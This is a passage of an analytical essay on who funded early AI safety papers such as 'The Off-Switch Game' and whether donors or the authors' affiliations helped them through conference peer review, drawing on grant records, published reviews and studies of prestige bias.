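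| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | FLI, which also funded FHI and MIRI | None in the byline | Learning what people value, as in Evans's FLI project |
| *The Off-Switch Game* | FLI and Open Philanthropy | Abbeel, at Berkeley and OpenAI | MIRI's shutdown problem |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI and the Berkeley centre, but not DeepMind | Leike, at DeepMind and FHI | A special case of the Berkeley game |

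A common donor explains little about what these papers contain. FLI's grant winners also studied autonomous weapons, the labour market and software verification. Even the most suggestive link is weak. In its FLI project, MIRI promised better models of agents that don't resist correction. *Safely Interruptible Agents* is on a similar subject, and Armstrong was a research associate at MIRI. But he had been working on that problem since 2010, and there is no evidence that MIRI paid him for this paper.

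Donors did matter at Berkeley, where the authors thanked them. Open Philanthropy's money probably didn't reach the first Berkeley paper before the CHAI grant, though it could have through its share of FLI's 2015 round. Open Philanthropy thought its gift had added about eight projects that would otherwise have missed the cut, and Russell's, with the largest project grant, is unlikely to have been one of them. It also noted that without the gift FLI might instead have made all the grants smaller, so there is no exact way to tell whether its money reached the paper.

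Shared staff can spread ideas more directly than a donor can. Armstrong took a problem he had worked on with MIRI's researchers into a paper with DeepMind. Abbeel's OpenAI affiliation is weaker evidence of this, because his three co-authors on *The Off-Switch Game* had also written the earlier paper with him in the same Berkeley group.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley based their off-switch model partly on the shutdown problem from the MIRI paper *Corrigibility*, but explained why they thought a different approach was needed. MIRI's approach had at best left the robot indifferent to the switch, while the Berkeley group wanted the robot to have a reason to leave the switch working. The same donors supported both groups, but this didn't prevent them from disagreeing, as researchers in any field do.

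### The charge of a closed community

The most detailed scholarly criticism comes from *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues. They studied the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other, and that members' moral convictions are closely tied to what they claim to know. On this view, outsiders need to understand the community's culture to evaluate its claims.

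Most of what the critics describe happened after 2017, when the community was much larger. But the donors' own records from the earlier period support some of the criticism. Open Philanthropy counted eight of FLI's 37 grants as going to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and to which Open Philanthropy itself had close ties. It thought these recipients would have been somewhat likely to do similar work without the money. Two more grants went to the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme, which Open Philanthropy later funded directly.

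The review that improved MIRI's standing shows how hard it was to get an outside opinion. Open Philanthropy had looked for a reviewer who was outstanding in machine learning and interested in AI safety. A reviewer with no interest in the subject might not read the work carefully, but requiring that interest excludes people who think the whole subject is misguided.

The community was small, and several people also changed roles within it. Long Ouyang received $99,750 from FLI in 2015 for work on making programming easier, and in 2022 he was first author of OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions. FLI thanked Nisan Stiennon as a donor in its annual report, and he was later first author of OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries.

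In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared big technology companies' funding of universities to the tobacco industry's. They found that, among computer science professors at four leading universities, including Berkeley, most of those whose funding they could establish had received money from these companies. Meredith Whittaker argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that academic AI research also depends on companies for data and computing power, so companies can influence it without giving any grants.

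This second kind of dependence hardly applies to the Berkeley papers, which consist mostly of theorems and small simulations that needed no company's computers. Open Philanthropy also had no product to protect, unlike a tobacco or technology company. But the comparison is harder to dismiss after March 2017, because CHAI's largest donor then had a seat on the board of OpenAI, which was building advanced AI, and had described OpenAI's leaders as sharing its values. Researchers at the centre who criticised OpenAI would have been criticising an organisation that their main donor helped to run. There is no evidence that this changed anything they wrote.

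The four papers don't fit well with the claim that the community mostly cited itself. *Safely Interruptible Agents* and *The Off-Switch Game* cite Omohundro and people around MIRI, because almost nobody else had written about machines that resist being switched off. But the proofs in the first rely on standard learning algorithms and Marcus Hutter's theory of general agents, and the second presents its main result as an application of a well-known theorem about the value of information. The preferences paper uses a formula from 1952 and builds on academic work unconnected to these donors.

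### The donors' reply

The donors argued that someone had to fund this work first. FLI wanted to support research that was too long-term, speculative or unfashionable for other funders, and told applicants that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor one for the NSF, DARPA or a company. Open Philanthropy considered the competition the first set of grants explicitly aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety. When it funded CHAI, it knew of no other donor likely to provide substantial money soon. The only funder willing to pay will provide a large share of the money, however carefully it behaves.

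The donors tried to reach beyond their own circle. FLI's winners included Francesca Rossi, then president of IJCAI, and Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI. Open Philanthropy thought the panel had chosen on quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or the existing safety community, but its own adviser sat on the panel, so this isn't an independent assessment. The list of winners is better evidence, since most of them had no obvious connection with effective altruism.

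It is less clear whether the money started much new work. FLI reported that its grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers by the spring of 2017 and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. But Open Philanthropy had become more concerned about researchers who presented their existing work as safety research. It also thought its own money had probably added little to the wider benefits, because the competition would have gone ahead anyway. These admissions make Open Philanthropy's account more credible, even though FLI's staff reviewed it before publication.

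Private donors and the US government both funded the early work of Russell's group. Most of the funding that Open Philanthropy listed for Russell's research before the CHAI grant was private, from the Leverhulme Trust and FLI. But DARPA was also supporting him, and Hadfield-Menell had an NSF fellowship.

Private funding may also have attracted public funding. According to Open Philanthropy, an NSF official contacted Russell partly because of FLI's open letter, and Russell pressed for language like FLI's in an NSF call for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like him might have more influence over public funders than it had expected. It also suspected a link between the competition and a DARPA programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence.

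The argument from neglect is convincing for 2015, when a few million dollars could pay for most of a new field's academic research, but it doesn't justify everything that followed. Open Philanthropy wrote that it often hesitated to provide too large a share of any organisation's budget, and that it was comfortable with its share at OpenAI but less so with other grantees in this area. Seven months later, it set out to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The first donors had so much influence because the field was neglected, but their use of that influence still needed outside checks.

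### Who pays now

The same donors still support some of the same researchers. Open Philanthropy gave $1,145,000 in 2018 for work by Abbeel and Aviv Tamar, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)*. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy gave $775,000 to Dragan's laboratory, according to its *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*. That same month, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical research on AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million on them, several times the size of FLI's 2015 round.

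Governments and companies now fund outside research too. In July 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, with support from Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and several philanthropic and public bodies. This makes funding less concentrated than it was in 2015, but some of the new funders are companies whose products the research is about. The laboratories also pay for their own safety research, but that spending is hard to compare with grants because it is part of their general budgets.

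FLI's finances have changed the most. Its spending rose from $2.9 million in 2015 to $46.2 million in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*. The 2025 total included $26.7 million in grants to charitable organisations, not all of them for AI safety research, and $5.8 million for media and outreach. FLI's largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who made a large unconditional gift in 2021. Tallinn still sits on its board. FLI accepts no money from governments or from companies trying to build AGI, and it lists Musk's SpaceXAI among those companies.

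## What the conference reviewers could see and what they wrote

An employer or donor could have helped a paper through review only if someone involved in the decision knew or guessed who had written it. All four conferences tried to prevent this with double-blind review, which hides authors' and reviewers' names from each other. But the rule didn't always cover the people who made the decisions, and three of the four papers were public under their authors' names before reviewing ended.

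### Who could see the names

UAI's *Submission Instructions* (2016) required authors to keep their identities and affiliations out of submissions. IJCAI's call for papers (2017) also required them to write about their own earlier work in the third person and leave unpublished work out of the references. IJCAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2017) extended the anonymity rule to authors' replies, even when a reviewer asked about an earlier publication of their own. NIPS had similar rules, and its *Author Guidelines* (2017) repeated the 2016 ban on acknowledgments, so NIPS reviewers saw neither the authors' employers nor their funding statements.

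These rules applied to reviewers. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) reports that area chairs, the senior reviewers who recommend decisions, did learn the authors' names for the papers they handled. Two of the analysis's five authors were the program chairs who ran the conference, so this is a first-hand account.

Area chairs at NIPS 2016 had a lot of power. There were 100 of them, each with 20 to 30 papers. For every paper, the area chair chose one senior reviewer by hand, and software assigned five others. The authors' replies included a private section that only area chairs could read. Each area chair then settled the decisions with a partner, and only difficult cases went to the program chairs. In *The review process for NIPS 2016*, their own account, von Luxburg, Guyon and colleagues (2016) say that they set no cut-off score and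 gave area chairs a lot of flexibility in using the scores. If the names of Russell and Abbeel helped *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they most likely did so through its area chair. The area chair's partner would have had to agree to the decision, and there is no direct evidence that the names helped.

By 2018 NIPS hid authors' names from area chairs and showed them only to program chairs and senior area chairs, a layer it had added in 2017 (*Reviewer, AC & SAC Guidelines*, 2018). It isn't clear whether this change came in time for the preferences paper. In its 2017 call, NIPS promised only that reviewers wouldn't know who the authors were, so the area chair may well have known.

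UAI and IJCAI are no clearer about their senior people. IJCAI's committee had four levels, from the program chair down to ordinary members, and its call for papers doesn't specify which levels count as reviewers. UAI's call has its sponsors' logos at the bottom, including the logo of Google, DeepMind's owner. Companies often sponsor such conferences, and nothing suggests the sponsors had any say in the reviewing.

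### When the names became public

Hiding the names on a submission does little good if the reviewer has already seen a preprint with the names on it. NIPS allowed authors to post preprints in both 2016 and 2017. It asked reviewers not to look for them, but a reviewer who already knew of one could still review the paper. The stricter 2018 guidelines forbade reviewers to search for authors' identities at all and told anyone who learned them by accident to inform the area chair.

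| Paper | Submission deadline | Names public | Authors' replies | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safely Interruptible Agents* | 1 March 2016 | By 1 June 2016 | 14–18 April 2016 | 6 May 2016 |
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | 20 May 2016 | Preprint in June 2016 | 17–22 July 2016 | Not in the NIPS calendar |
| *The Off-Switch Game* | 20 February 2017 | Preprint by the end of 2016 | 28–29 March 2017 | 23 April 2017 |
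| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | 19 May 2017 | 12–13 June 2017 | 24–30 July 2017 | 4 September 2017 |

The UAI reviewers had the least chance of knowing who wrote the paper they were reviewing. MIRI announced *Safely Interruptible Agents* 26 days after the decision, though a draft may have circulated privately earlier. A reviewer who knew the subject might still have guessed that Armstrong was an author, because he had written or co-written the earlier attempts at the problem that the paper cites, and very few other people were working on it.

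The preprint of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* was online while the NIPS reviewers were at work. A search for the title would probably have turned up the names of the four Berkeley researchers who wrote it, but NIPS had asked reviewers not to make that kind of search. The reviewers wrote before CHAI launched, and so before the publicity for the new centre.

*The Off-Switch Game* was public before it was submitted to IJCAI, first as a preprint and then, 16 days before the deadline, as a workshop paper. This broke no rule, since IJCAI exempted workshops from its ban on submitting the same work twice. The paper also builds directly on the Berkeley game, which was in print by then, so a reviewer who recognised the game could easily have guessed who wrote the new paper.

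The preferences paper had by far the most publicity. It was submitted by 19 May 2017, and DeepMind and OpenAI announced it on 12 and 13 June, twelve weeks before the decision. OpenAI's announcement has almost the same title as the paper and names the three DeepMind authors. On 13 June The Register covered the paper under the headline "OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer", mentioned that it was on arXiv, the main preprint site, and quoted Amodei as a co-author.

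The dates that NIPS gave authors in 2017 don't include the review period. The 2018 guidelines do, and the two schedules are otherwise almost identical, with the 2018 deadline, author replies and decisions each within a few days of the 2017 date. In 2018, NIPS assigned papers to reviewers between 14 and 16 June, and the reviewers wrote their reviews between 21 June and 11 July. If the 2017 schedule was similar, the two laboratories publicised the paper in the same week that NIPS assigned it to reviewers, who wrote their reviews over the following month.

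Nobody has published whether these reviewers noticed. The slides for NIPS's *opening remarks* (2017) give figures for the whole conference. Authors had posted 43% of the submissions online. The slides also give 10% for "saw", without specifying whether that means reviewers or papers. NIPS accepted 29% of the posted papers, including 35% of those that had been seen and 25% of those that hadn't. These rates imply that roughly 40% of the posted papers had been seen (between 30% and 50%, allowing for rounding). The preferences paper, which had two company announcements and press coverage, was surely more likely than most to have been seen.

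The acceptance rate was 15% for papers that their authors hadn't posted. The program chairs noted on a slide that many hypotheses fit the data. Being seen may help a paper, but authors may also post the papers they are proudest of, and better papers may circulate more widely.

### Four reviews of the Berkeley paper

NIPS (2016) published four anonymous reviews of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, while papers that year received about six on average. All four reviewers rated their confidence 2 out of 3, meaning they had read everything and understood it reasonably well. Level 3 was for experts in the area, so none of them claimed to be an expert, although the area chair was supposed to make sure that every paper had at least three highly competent reviewers.

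Three of the four reviewers liked the model. Reviewer 1 thought it was novel, and useful where a robot can interact with the person teaching it. Their main complaint was that the experiments used no real data and so gave little reason to believe the model would work in practice.

Reviewer 1 also asked a good question about the example with paperclips and staples, in which the human and the robot have different options: would she still need to teach if both could do the same things? In this example she wouldn't. If the robot could also make only two staples, two paperclips or one of each, it would do best by copying an ordinary expert, because two of whichever item she prefers are always worth at least as much to her as one of each. She would gain nothing by demonstrating differently. The paper's simulation is a better answer to the reviewer, because the teacher and the robot moved around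 the grid in the same way and the teaching routes still helped.

Reviewer 2 began, "My opinion on this paper is quite mixed". The reviewer found the paper generally clear and liked its general framework and the insight that came from it, but found some proofs "a bit hand wavy" and the theoretical results straightforward. They thought it strange that the human should know the probabilities of her own possible preferences, when she could simply know what she wants, and suggested treating those probabilities as the robot's prior belief. They also wondered whether teaching did better in the simulation only because the robot saw a single demonstration, since an ordinary expert who could give several might have taught it just as much. The reviewer listed typing errors by line number, which suggests that they had read the paper closely.

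Reviewer 3 said the theoretical results "did not seem particularly deep" and thought the paper's value depended on how realistic and important the model was. The reviewer wanted a motivating example much earlier, since the first one came on page 6 of a paper limited to eight pages. The reviewer found the improvement in the simulation quite significant but admitted not really understanding what the human and the robot were doing in it.

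Reviewer 4, the harshest, found the problem interesting and the paper well written but called the overall contribution doubtful in both technical quality and novelty. Among other things, the reviewer objected to the assumption that the human demonstrates as an expert working alone. The paper argues that this is a poor way to teach, so the reviewer seems to have been partly agreeing with it without noticing.

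The more serious objection was to two of the proofs. Theorem 1 reduces the two-player game to a problem for one player, an imagined coordinator who tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule for what to do under each possible preference. The proof relied on the claim that the robot could simulate this coordinator. Reviewer 4 wrote that this claim contradicted the paper's own definition, because the coordinator also chooses the human's rule, and called the proof "either wrong or not clear enough". The reviewer didn't find the proof of Theorem 3 mathematically sound either. The reduction in Theorem 1 adapts a known result in control theory, so a badly written proof is more likely than a false theorem.

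This objection could have been enough to get the paper rejected. In its 2016 call for papers, NIPS warned that it might reject a submission for a fatal flaw, such as a wrong proof, without considering anything else. Reviewers could flag such flaws on their forms, but the published page doesn't show whether Reviewer 4 did. The proofs were in the supplementary material, which reviewers were free to ignore, and the other three might not have checked them as carefully. The authors could answer in July, but NIPS didn't publish their reply. Shah and colleagues found that reviewers' scores across the conference changed little after the replies.

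The printed paper includes an extra experiment on how rational the robot should expect the human to be. It may have been a response to two reviewers who had complained about the evidence or asked about the original experiment. But it was another simulation, and Reviewer 1 had wanted real data.

### Three reviews of the preferences paper

In 2017 NIPS stopped using volunteer reviewers and aimed for at least three reviews of each paper. The three reviews that NIPS (2017) published for the preferences paper are shorter on average than the Berkeley ones.

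Reviewer 1 explicitly recommended acceptance because the problem was important, the approach interesting and the experiments well conducted. The reviewer also predicted, correctly, that the paper would "get a lot of attention from the community". The paper had probably already been in the news by then, so the reviewer may have been describing attention it was already getting, or may have just had good judgement.

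In three sentences, Reviewer 2 described the paper as an application of existing systems to much higher-dimensional problems and called the method a trivial extension "without any major difficulties". That quoted claim is hard to accept, given how unreliable deep reinforcement learning was in 2017. But Reviewer 2 was right that the idea wasn't new, as the paper acknowledged.

Reviewer 3 found the paper interesting, clear and technically sound, but hesitated to accept it mainly because it seemed "rather incremental" compared with earlier work on learning from preferences. The reviewer was also suspicious of a result in some robot tasks, where an agent trained on the choices of a program that knew the true reward did better than an agent that received the true reward directly. The program's choices contain less information than the reward itself, so the reviewer expected the agent trained on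 them to do strictly worse. The authors attributed the result to the learned reward being smoother, and the reviewer wanted a more rigorous analysis.

Reviewer 1 had similarly suggested that a person comparing two clips probably judges how promising the situation looks as well as the reward earned so far, which would give the agent useful hints along the way. This fits the racing game Enduro, where people gave the agent credit for closing in on the next car. It doesn't explain the result that bothered Reviewer 3, because there a program chose between the clips, counting only the true reward.

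### What the reviews leave open

The reviews omit the reviewers' scores. In 2016 every reviewer scored a paper from 1 to 5 on technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity, with 3 meaning good enough for a poster and roughly in the top 30%. A reviewer could write a page of complaints and still give 3s, so we can only guess whether Reviewer 2 or Reviewer 4 of the Berkeley paper did that. The 2017 reviews also omit the reviewers' confidence.

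The meta-reviews, in which an area chair sums up the case for the decision, are also missing from both papers' pages. NIPS had promised in both calls to publish them, although in its 2016 instructions to authors it had promised only the reviews. The meta-reviews matter more than the reviews for the question of favouritism, because an area chair at NIPS 2016 knew the authors' names and the reviewers officially didn't.

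None of the seven reviews mentions a university, a company, a preprint or a guess about who the authors were. This is only weak evidence that the reviewers didn't know. The authors would read the reviews, and NIPS would publish them if it accepted the paper, so a reviewer who had recognised OpenAI's backflipping robot from the news would have had good reason not to mention it.

None of the seven reviewers mentioned long-term risk either, or safety, or whether people could keep control of a very capable machine. Reviewer 3 of the Berkeley paper came closest, suggesting that it say more about its King Midas analogy "since not all readers might be familiar". Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he got what he asked for instead of what he wanted. The paper uses his story to illustrate the danger of giving a machine the wrong purpose, but the reviewer commented only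 on how the analogy was presented. All seven reviewers discussed the papers as ordinary machine learning, which suggests that the worry behind the work didn't affect their opinions of it.

No comparable record seems to exist for the other two papers. NIPS promised in its call for papers to publish reviews, but UAI and IJCAI did not. Both did let authors respond to reviews, so they would have sent out the reviews of *Safely Interruptible Agents* and *The Off-Switch Game*, and copies may survive in somebody's email.

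### Mixed reviews and acceptance

Someone who suspects favouritism can make a reasonable case from these pages. One reviewer doubted two of the proofs in the Berkeley paper and another had mixed feelings, and only one of the preferences paper's three reviewers clearly recommended it. NIPS still accepted both papers, though it took only 23% of submissions in 2016 and 21% in 2017. In 2016 at least, the area chair knew that one of the authors had written the standard textbook on AI.

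But reviewers of the same paper often disagree. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes an experiment at NIPS 2014 in which the organisers sent about 170 papers to two separate committees. Shah and colleagues cite the experiment as showing high disagreement. With that much disagreement, many papers by unknown authors must also have been accepted with one enthusiastic reviewer and one hostile one. An area chair could decide, without thinking of Berkeley or DeepMind, that a new model outweighed a badly explained proof, or that making an old idea work on Atari games was worth publishing.

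An acceptance is only weak evidence that area chairs favoured well-known groups. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that papers with reviews like these are accepted 50% of the time without such favouritism and 70% of the time with it. Seeing one accepted then multiplies the odds of favouritism by 1.4, which would move someone who started at 50% to about 58%.

To do better, we would need to know what happened to papers by obscure authors with similar reviews. NIPS published reviews only for the papers it accepted, so we can't make that comparison. In 2016 the program chairs exhibited some rejected papers because they thought the review process must have missed some "hidden gems", whoever the authors were. The exhibition included only authors who volunteered, so it can't serve as a comparison group.

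## Whether affiliation made acceptance easier

A well-known employer helped these papers get accepted only if the people deciding could find out where the authors worked, this made them more likely to accept, and the papers were close enough to the borderline for a slight preference to change the decision. The answer may differ from paper to paper.

### Knowing the affiliation

For three of the four papers, someone involved in the decision could have known the authors' affiliations, either because NIPS told its area chairs or because the paper was already online. The case that affiliation helped is weakest for *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which seems to have become public only after UAI had accepted it.

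A reviewer who knows the affiliation may not be impressed by it. Berkeley and Google were famous in machine learning, but OpenAI was less than two years old when NIPS reviewed the preferences paper. FHI was a small institute run by a philosopher, and MIRI had little standing at the large conferences. A sceptical reviewer might even have held an FHI or MIRI affiliation against a paper. So affiliation most plausibly helped papers from Berkeley and DeepMind.

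### What a known name is worth

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes the best-known experiment on this question in computer science, which took place in the same period. WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, split its reviewers at random into two groups of 121. One group could see authors' names and affiliations, both when choosing which papers they wanted to review and when reviewing them, while the other group couldn't. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, though some reviews never arrived.

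Tomkins and colleagues used the scores from reviewers who couldn't see names as a measure of each paper's quality. They then asked what else affected the chance of a positive score from reviewers who could see them. A famous author multiplied the odds of a positive score by 1.63, an author from a university in the world's top 50 for computer science by 1.58, and an author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a paper with a 25% chance of a positive score has odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 2.10 raises its chance to about 41%.

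These are large effects, but the estimates are rough. The uncertainty range for the company multiplier is about 1.3 to 3.4. The measure of quality is also poor, because the two reviewers who couldn't see names often disagreed (their scores had a correlation of 0.38). If papers from Google really were better on average, a poor measure would miss part of the difference, and the estimated effect of Google's name would include that part. *The role of author identities in peer review* cites published concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

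The experiment also stopped before the conference made its decisions, because the organisers didn't want a paper's chances to depend on which reviewers it got. They showed everyone the names for the discussion that followed. The reviewers who had just learned the names changed 41 scores and the others changed 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Names may matter less to reviewers who have already formed an opinion.

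A cleaner design sends out one article under different names, so quality can't vary. *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment that did this with more than 3,300 researchers. Naming a prominent author instead of a less established one increased the acceptance rate by as much as six times. Chen and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how far a result from one article extends to others.

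In both experiments, the organisers showed some reviewers the names. The four conferences tried to hide names from reviewers, so a closer comparison is the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference that publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers.

ICLR let reviewers see authors' names in 2017 and hid them from 2018. Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, divided the papers into thirds by their authors' citation counts. After the change, average scores fell for the most cited third and didn't change significantly for the rest. Acceptances didn't change significantly either, probably because most of the affected papers were good enough to get in anyway. But ICLR accepted about half of its submissions in those years, by their count, while NIPS accepted about a fifth, so the same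 drop in scores could have kept more papers out of NIPS.

Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020), in *An Open Review of OpenReview*, studied the decisions of ICLR's area chairs from 2017 to 2020 by comparing papers with the same average score. Coming from one of the ten top-ranked universities raised a paper's chance of acceptance as much as an extra 0.15 points on that average would. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell accounted for most of this effect, so Berkeley probably gained little. When the researchers also took the last author's reputation into account, the advantage was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.072), although they still describe it as significant.

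Tran and colleagues' results for companies come closest to direct evidence about DeepMind. The 303 papers from Google and DeepMind had an advantage of 0.007 points, effectively zero, even though more than a fifth of the area chairs in 2020 came from those two organisations. Microsoft's papers did worse than others with the same scores. These figures cover only the area chairs' decisions, so they would miss any advantage Google's papers had already gained from reviewers who recognised the work and scored it higher.

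Chen and colleagues got the opposite result for universities. They took 5,313 borderline ICLR papers from 2017 to 2022 and matched each paper from a high-ranking institution with a similar one from elsewhere. Area chairs were slightly less likely to accept the high-ranking institution's paper. Its odds of acceptance were about 0.82 times as high, with an uncertainty range of 0.67 to 1.00, so there may have been no difference. Chen and colleagues ranked institutions by how many papers ICLR had previously accepted from them, rather than by general reputation.

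*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026), the largest study of area chairs, covers 10,416 borderline papers from 2019 to 2025. Papers without an author from one of the top 25 computer science universities had an acceptance rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower than others with the same scores. The gap was 3.4 points among papers posted as preprints before the decision and 0.2 points among papers without a preprint.

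Ibrahim and colleagues tested this result by shuffling the prestige labels at random thousands of times. Chance alone often produced a gap as large as the one in the data for 2019 to 2025. In ICLR 2026, whose papers they hadn't looked at when they planned the analysis, the gap was 2.8 points, and chance produced one that large only about 3% of the time. The gap also depends on the ranking they use, and it doesn't grow steadily with fame. Universities ranked 11 to 25 had an advantage of 1.7 points over those outside the top 25, while the top ten had an advantage of only 0.5, which counts against the idea that Berkeley's name was decisive.

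They also tested whether area chairs demanded more from less prestigious authors. If so, accepted papers by those authors should have been better than the rest and received more citations, but they received fewer. Area chairs may have used a known name as a guide to quality and guessed fairly well. Or prestigious authors may get more citations for equally good work because more people notice it. Either way, a famous affiliation could have made acceptance easier without the paper being any worse than the others.

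In the newest study, *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted the institutions behind ICLR 2026 submissions into ten tiers, with Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the top one. Reviewers' scores rose with prestige, and rose faster for papers that were online before the review started. The extra rise across all ten tiers was 0.06 to 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 10. It was concentrated near the borderline, and it wasn't significant when they used only the first author's institution. They also had five AI models review the same papers with different descriptions of the author. Four of the models gave high-reputation authors 0.2 to 0.6 points more than low-reputation ones, but this doesn't tell us much about human reviewers in 2016.

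To make the other results easier to compare, the table shows the chance of acceptance for a paper with the better-known name, assuming that a paper from an ordinary institution would have a 50% chance.

| Source | Advantage | What the chance refers to | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomkins and colleagues | Top company | One reviewer's positive score | 68% |
| Tomkins and colleagues | Top-50 university | One reviewer's positive score | 61% |
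| Tran and colleagues | Top-ten university | Acceptance | 57% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Top-25 university, with a preprint | Acceptance | 53% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Top-25 university, no preprint | Acceptance | 50% |
| Chen and colleagues | High-ranking institution | Acceptance | 45% |

The estimated advantage gets smaller as the conditions studied get closer to those at the four conferences. A borderline Berkeley paper seems to have had an advantage of a few percentage points. There is much less evidence for DeepMind and OpenAI, because most of these studies rank only universities.

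The 53% may be too low for NIPS in 2016. NIPS told its area chairs who wrote each paper, whereas ICLR area chairs could find out from a preprint but might not have. If only half of the ICLR area chairs had noticed the preprints, the effect on those who did would be about 7 points. The 53% could also be too high, because authors may post the papers they are most confident about. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier study of five years of ICLR, which estimated that posting early had only a small effect on acceptance, similar for well-known and little-known authors.

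### How close the papers were to the line

An advantage of a few points matters only for a paper whose acceptance was in doubt. NIPS has twice measured how many papers that is by having two committees judge the same submissions. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the programme in 2014, reported that year's results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe a larger version from 2021, when the conference had grown more than fivefold. They picked a tenth of the submissions at random and didn't tell either committee that the other had the same paper.

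| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

An accepted paper had about an even chance of being accepted by a different committee. The 2014 figure is uncertain because it comes from only 87 acceptances, but the 2021 experiment had almost the same result with far more papers. The committees did better than chance. In 2021 they disagreed on 23% of papers, compared with the 35% expected if they had accepted the same number at random. They agreed more often on which papers to reject, as only about 15% of the papers that one committee rejected were accepted by the other.

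Cortes and Lawrence estimated in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that the other reviewers didn't share, even after correcting for some reviewers being stricter than others.

It is therefore reasonable to assume that an accepted NIPS paper was near the acceptance threshold unless there is evidence otherwise. The mixed reviews of the two NIPS papers also suggest that they were borderline. UAI and IJCAI don't seem to have run similar experiments, and the papers they accepted may have been easy decisions.

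The two-committee experiments measure chance rather than favouritism. If a famous name impressed reviewers, it would tend to impress both committees, and its effect would look like agreement. The experiments show that a name could have affected acceptance, but not whether it did.

Suppose a paper had a 50% chance of acceptance under an unknown name, and a famous name raised this to 53.4%, as in the ICLR papers with preprints. Then about 6% of such papers that got in would have been rejected without the famous name. If the much larger company effect from the web search conference carried over in full to the final decision, the figure would be about 26%, so even under that generous assumption, most of the accepted papers would have got in anyway.

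Rejection would often only have delayed publication. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NIPS rejected in 2014 and found 680, of which 427 had appeared at other venues. These included 72 at AAAI, 14 at IJCAI and 11 at UAI, and 15 papers got into NIPS in a later year. If NIPS had rejected the Berkeley paper in 2016, its four authors would probably have sent it somewhere else within months.

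The later fame of the preferences paper also does not show that accepting it was an easy decision. Among the papers that NIPS accepted in 2014, reviewers' scores did not correlate significantly with citations seven years later, and one rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

### Help before submission

Affiliation could also have helped by making the papers better before review, and hiding the names from reviewers would not prevent that.

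Co-authors are the most obvious help an affiliation provides. Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student, had three experienced co-authors on both Berkeley papers. A supervisor who has been through many rounds of review can tell a student which theorem to put first and which experiment a reviewer will ask for. Professors at a leading university, in turn, can recruit students who can spend months on proofs and simulations.

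The laboratories paid for their employees' time and for the computers. The preferences paper needed roughly 200 training runs for its Atari results alone, and six people who could get an unreliable method to work. Experts such as Evans and Orseau also read it before peer review. An independent researcher with the same idea might not have known anyone to ask for comments.

Knowing what a conference expects of a paper also helps. The 2014 NIPS reviewer instructions, which Cortes and Lawrence reprint, include the question "Is this a complete piece of work, or merely a position paper?" Much of the earlier writing on long-term AI risk would have counted as position papers, however good its arguments. The Berkeley group formulated the concern as a game, with theorems and a simulation, which is probably one reason its NIPS reviewers didn't discuss long-term risk.

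Papers from prestigious institutions kept most of their scoring advantage when reviewers had no preprint to look up. This is consistent with the institutions helping mainly before review, rather than through reviewers recognizing the authors. Zhao and colleagues found that, for papers with no public preprint before the decisions, scores rose by 0.042 to 0.057 points with each tier of prestige, depending on how they combined the authors' institutions. For papers already online before review, the rise was 0.049 to 0.072 points. The advantage without a preprint was therefore 70% to 86% as large.

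This fits the idea that affiliation helps before submission. But some reviewers will have guessed who wrote a paper even without a preprint, so part of the remaining advantage may still come from names. Strong institutions also hire strong researchers, who might have written equally good papers elsewhere. In that case, affiliation is a sign of ability and didn't help much. Abbeel's reputation, for example, depended on work he would presumably have done at any good university.

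Help before submission may be no fairer than favouritism. *The present and future of peer review*, a survey of the evidence, points out that groups can get unequal results even if no individual decision is biased, because people start with different experience and from different positions. A researcher without colleagues, students or paid time has a worse chance either way, but the remedies differ. A conference can reduce favouritism by hiding names better, while only funders and employers can do much about time, computers and colleagues.

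### Papers from elsewhere

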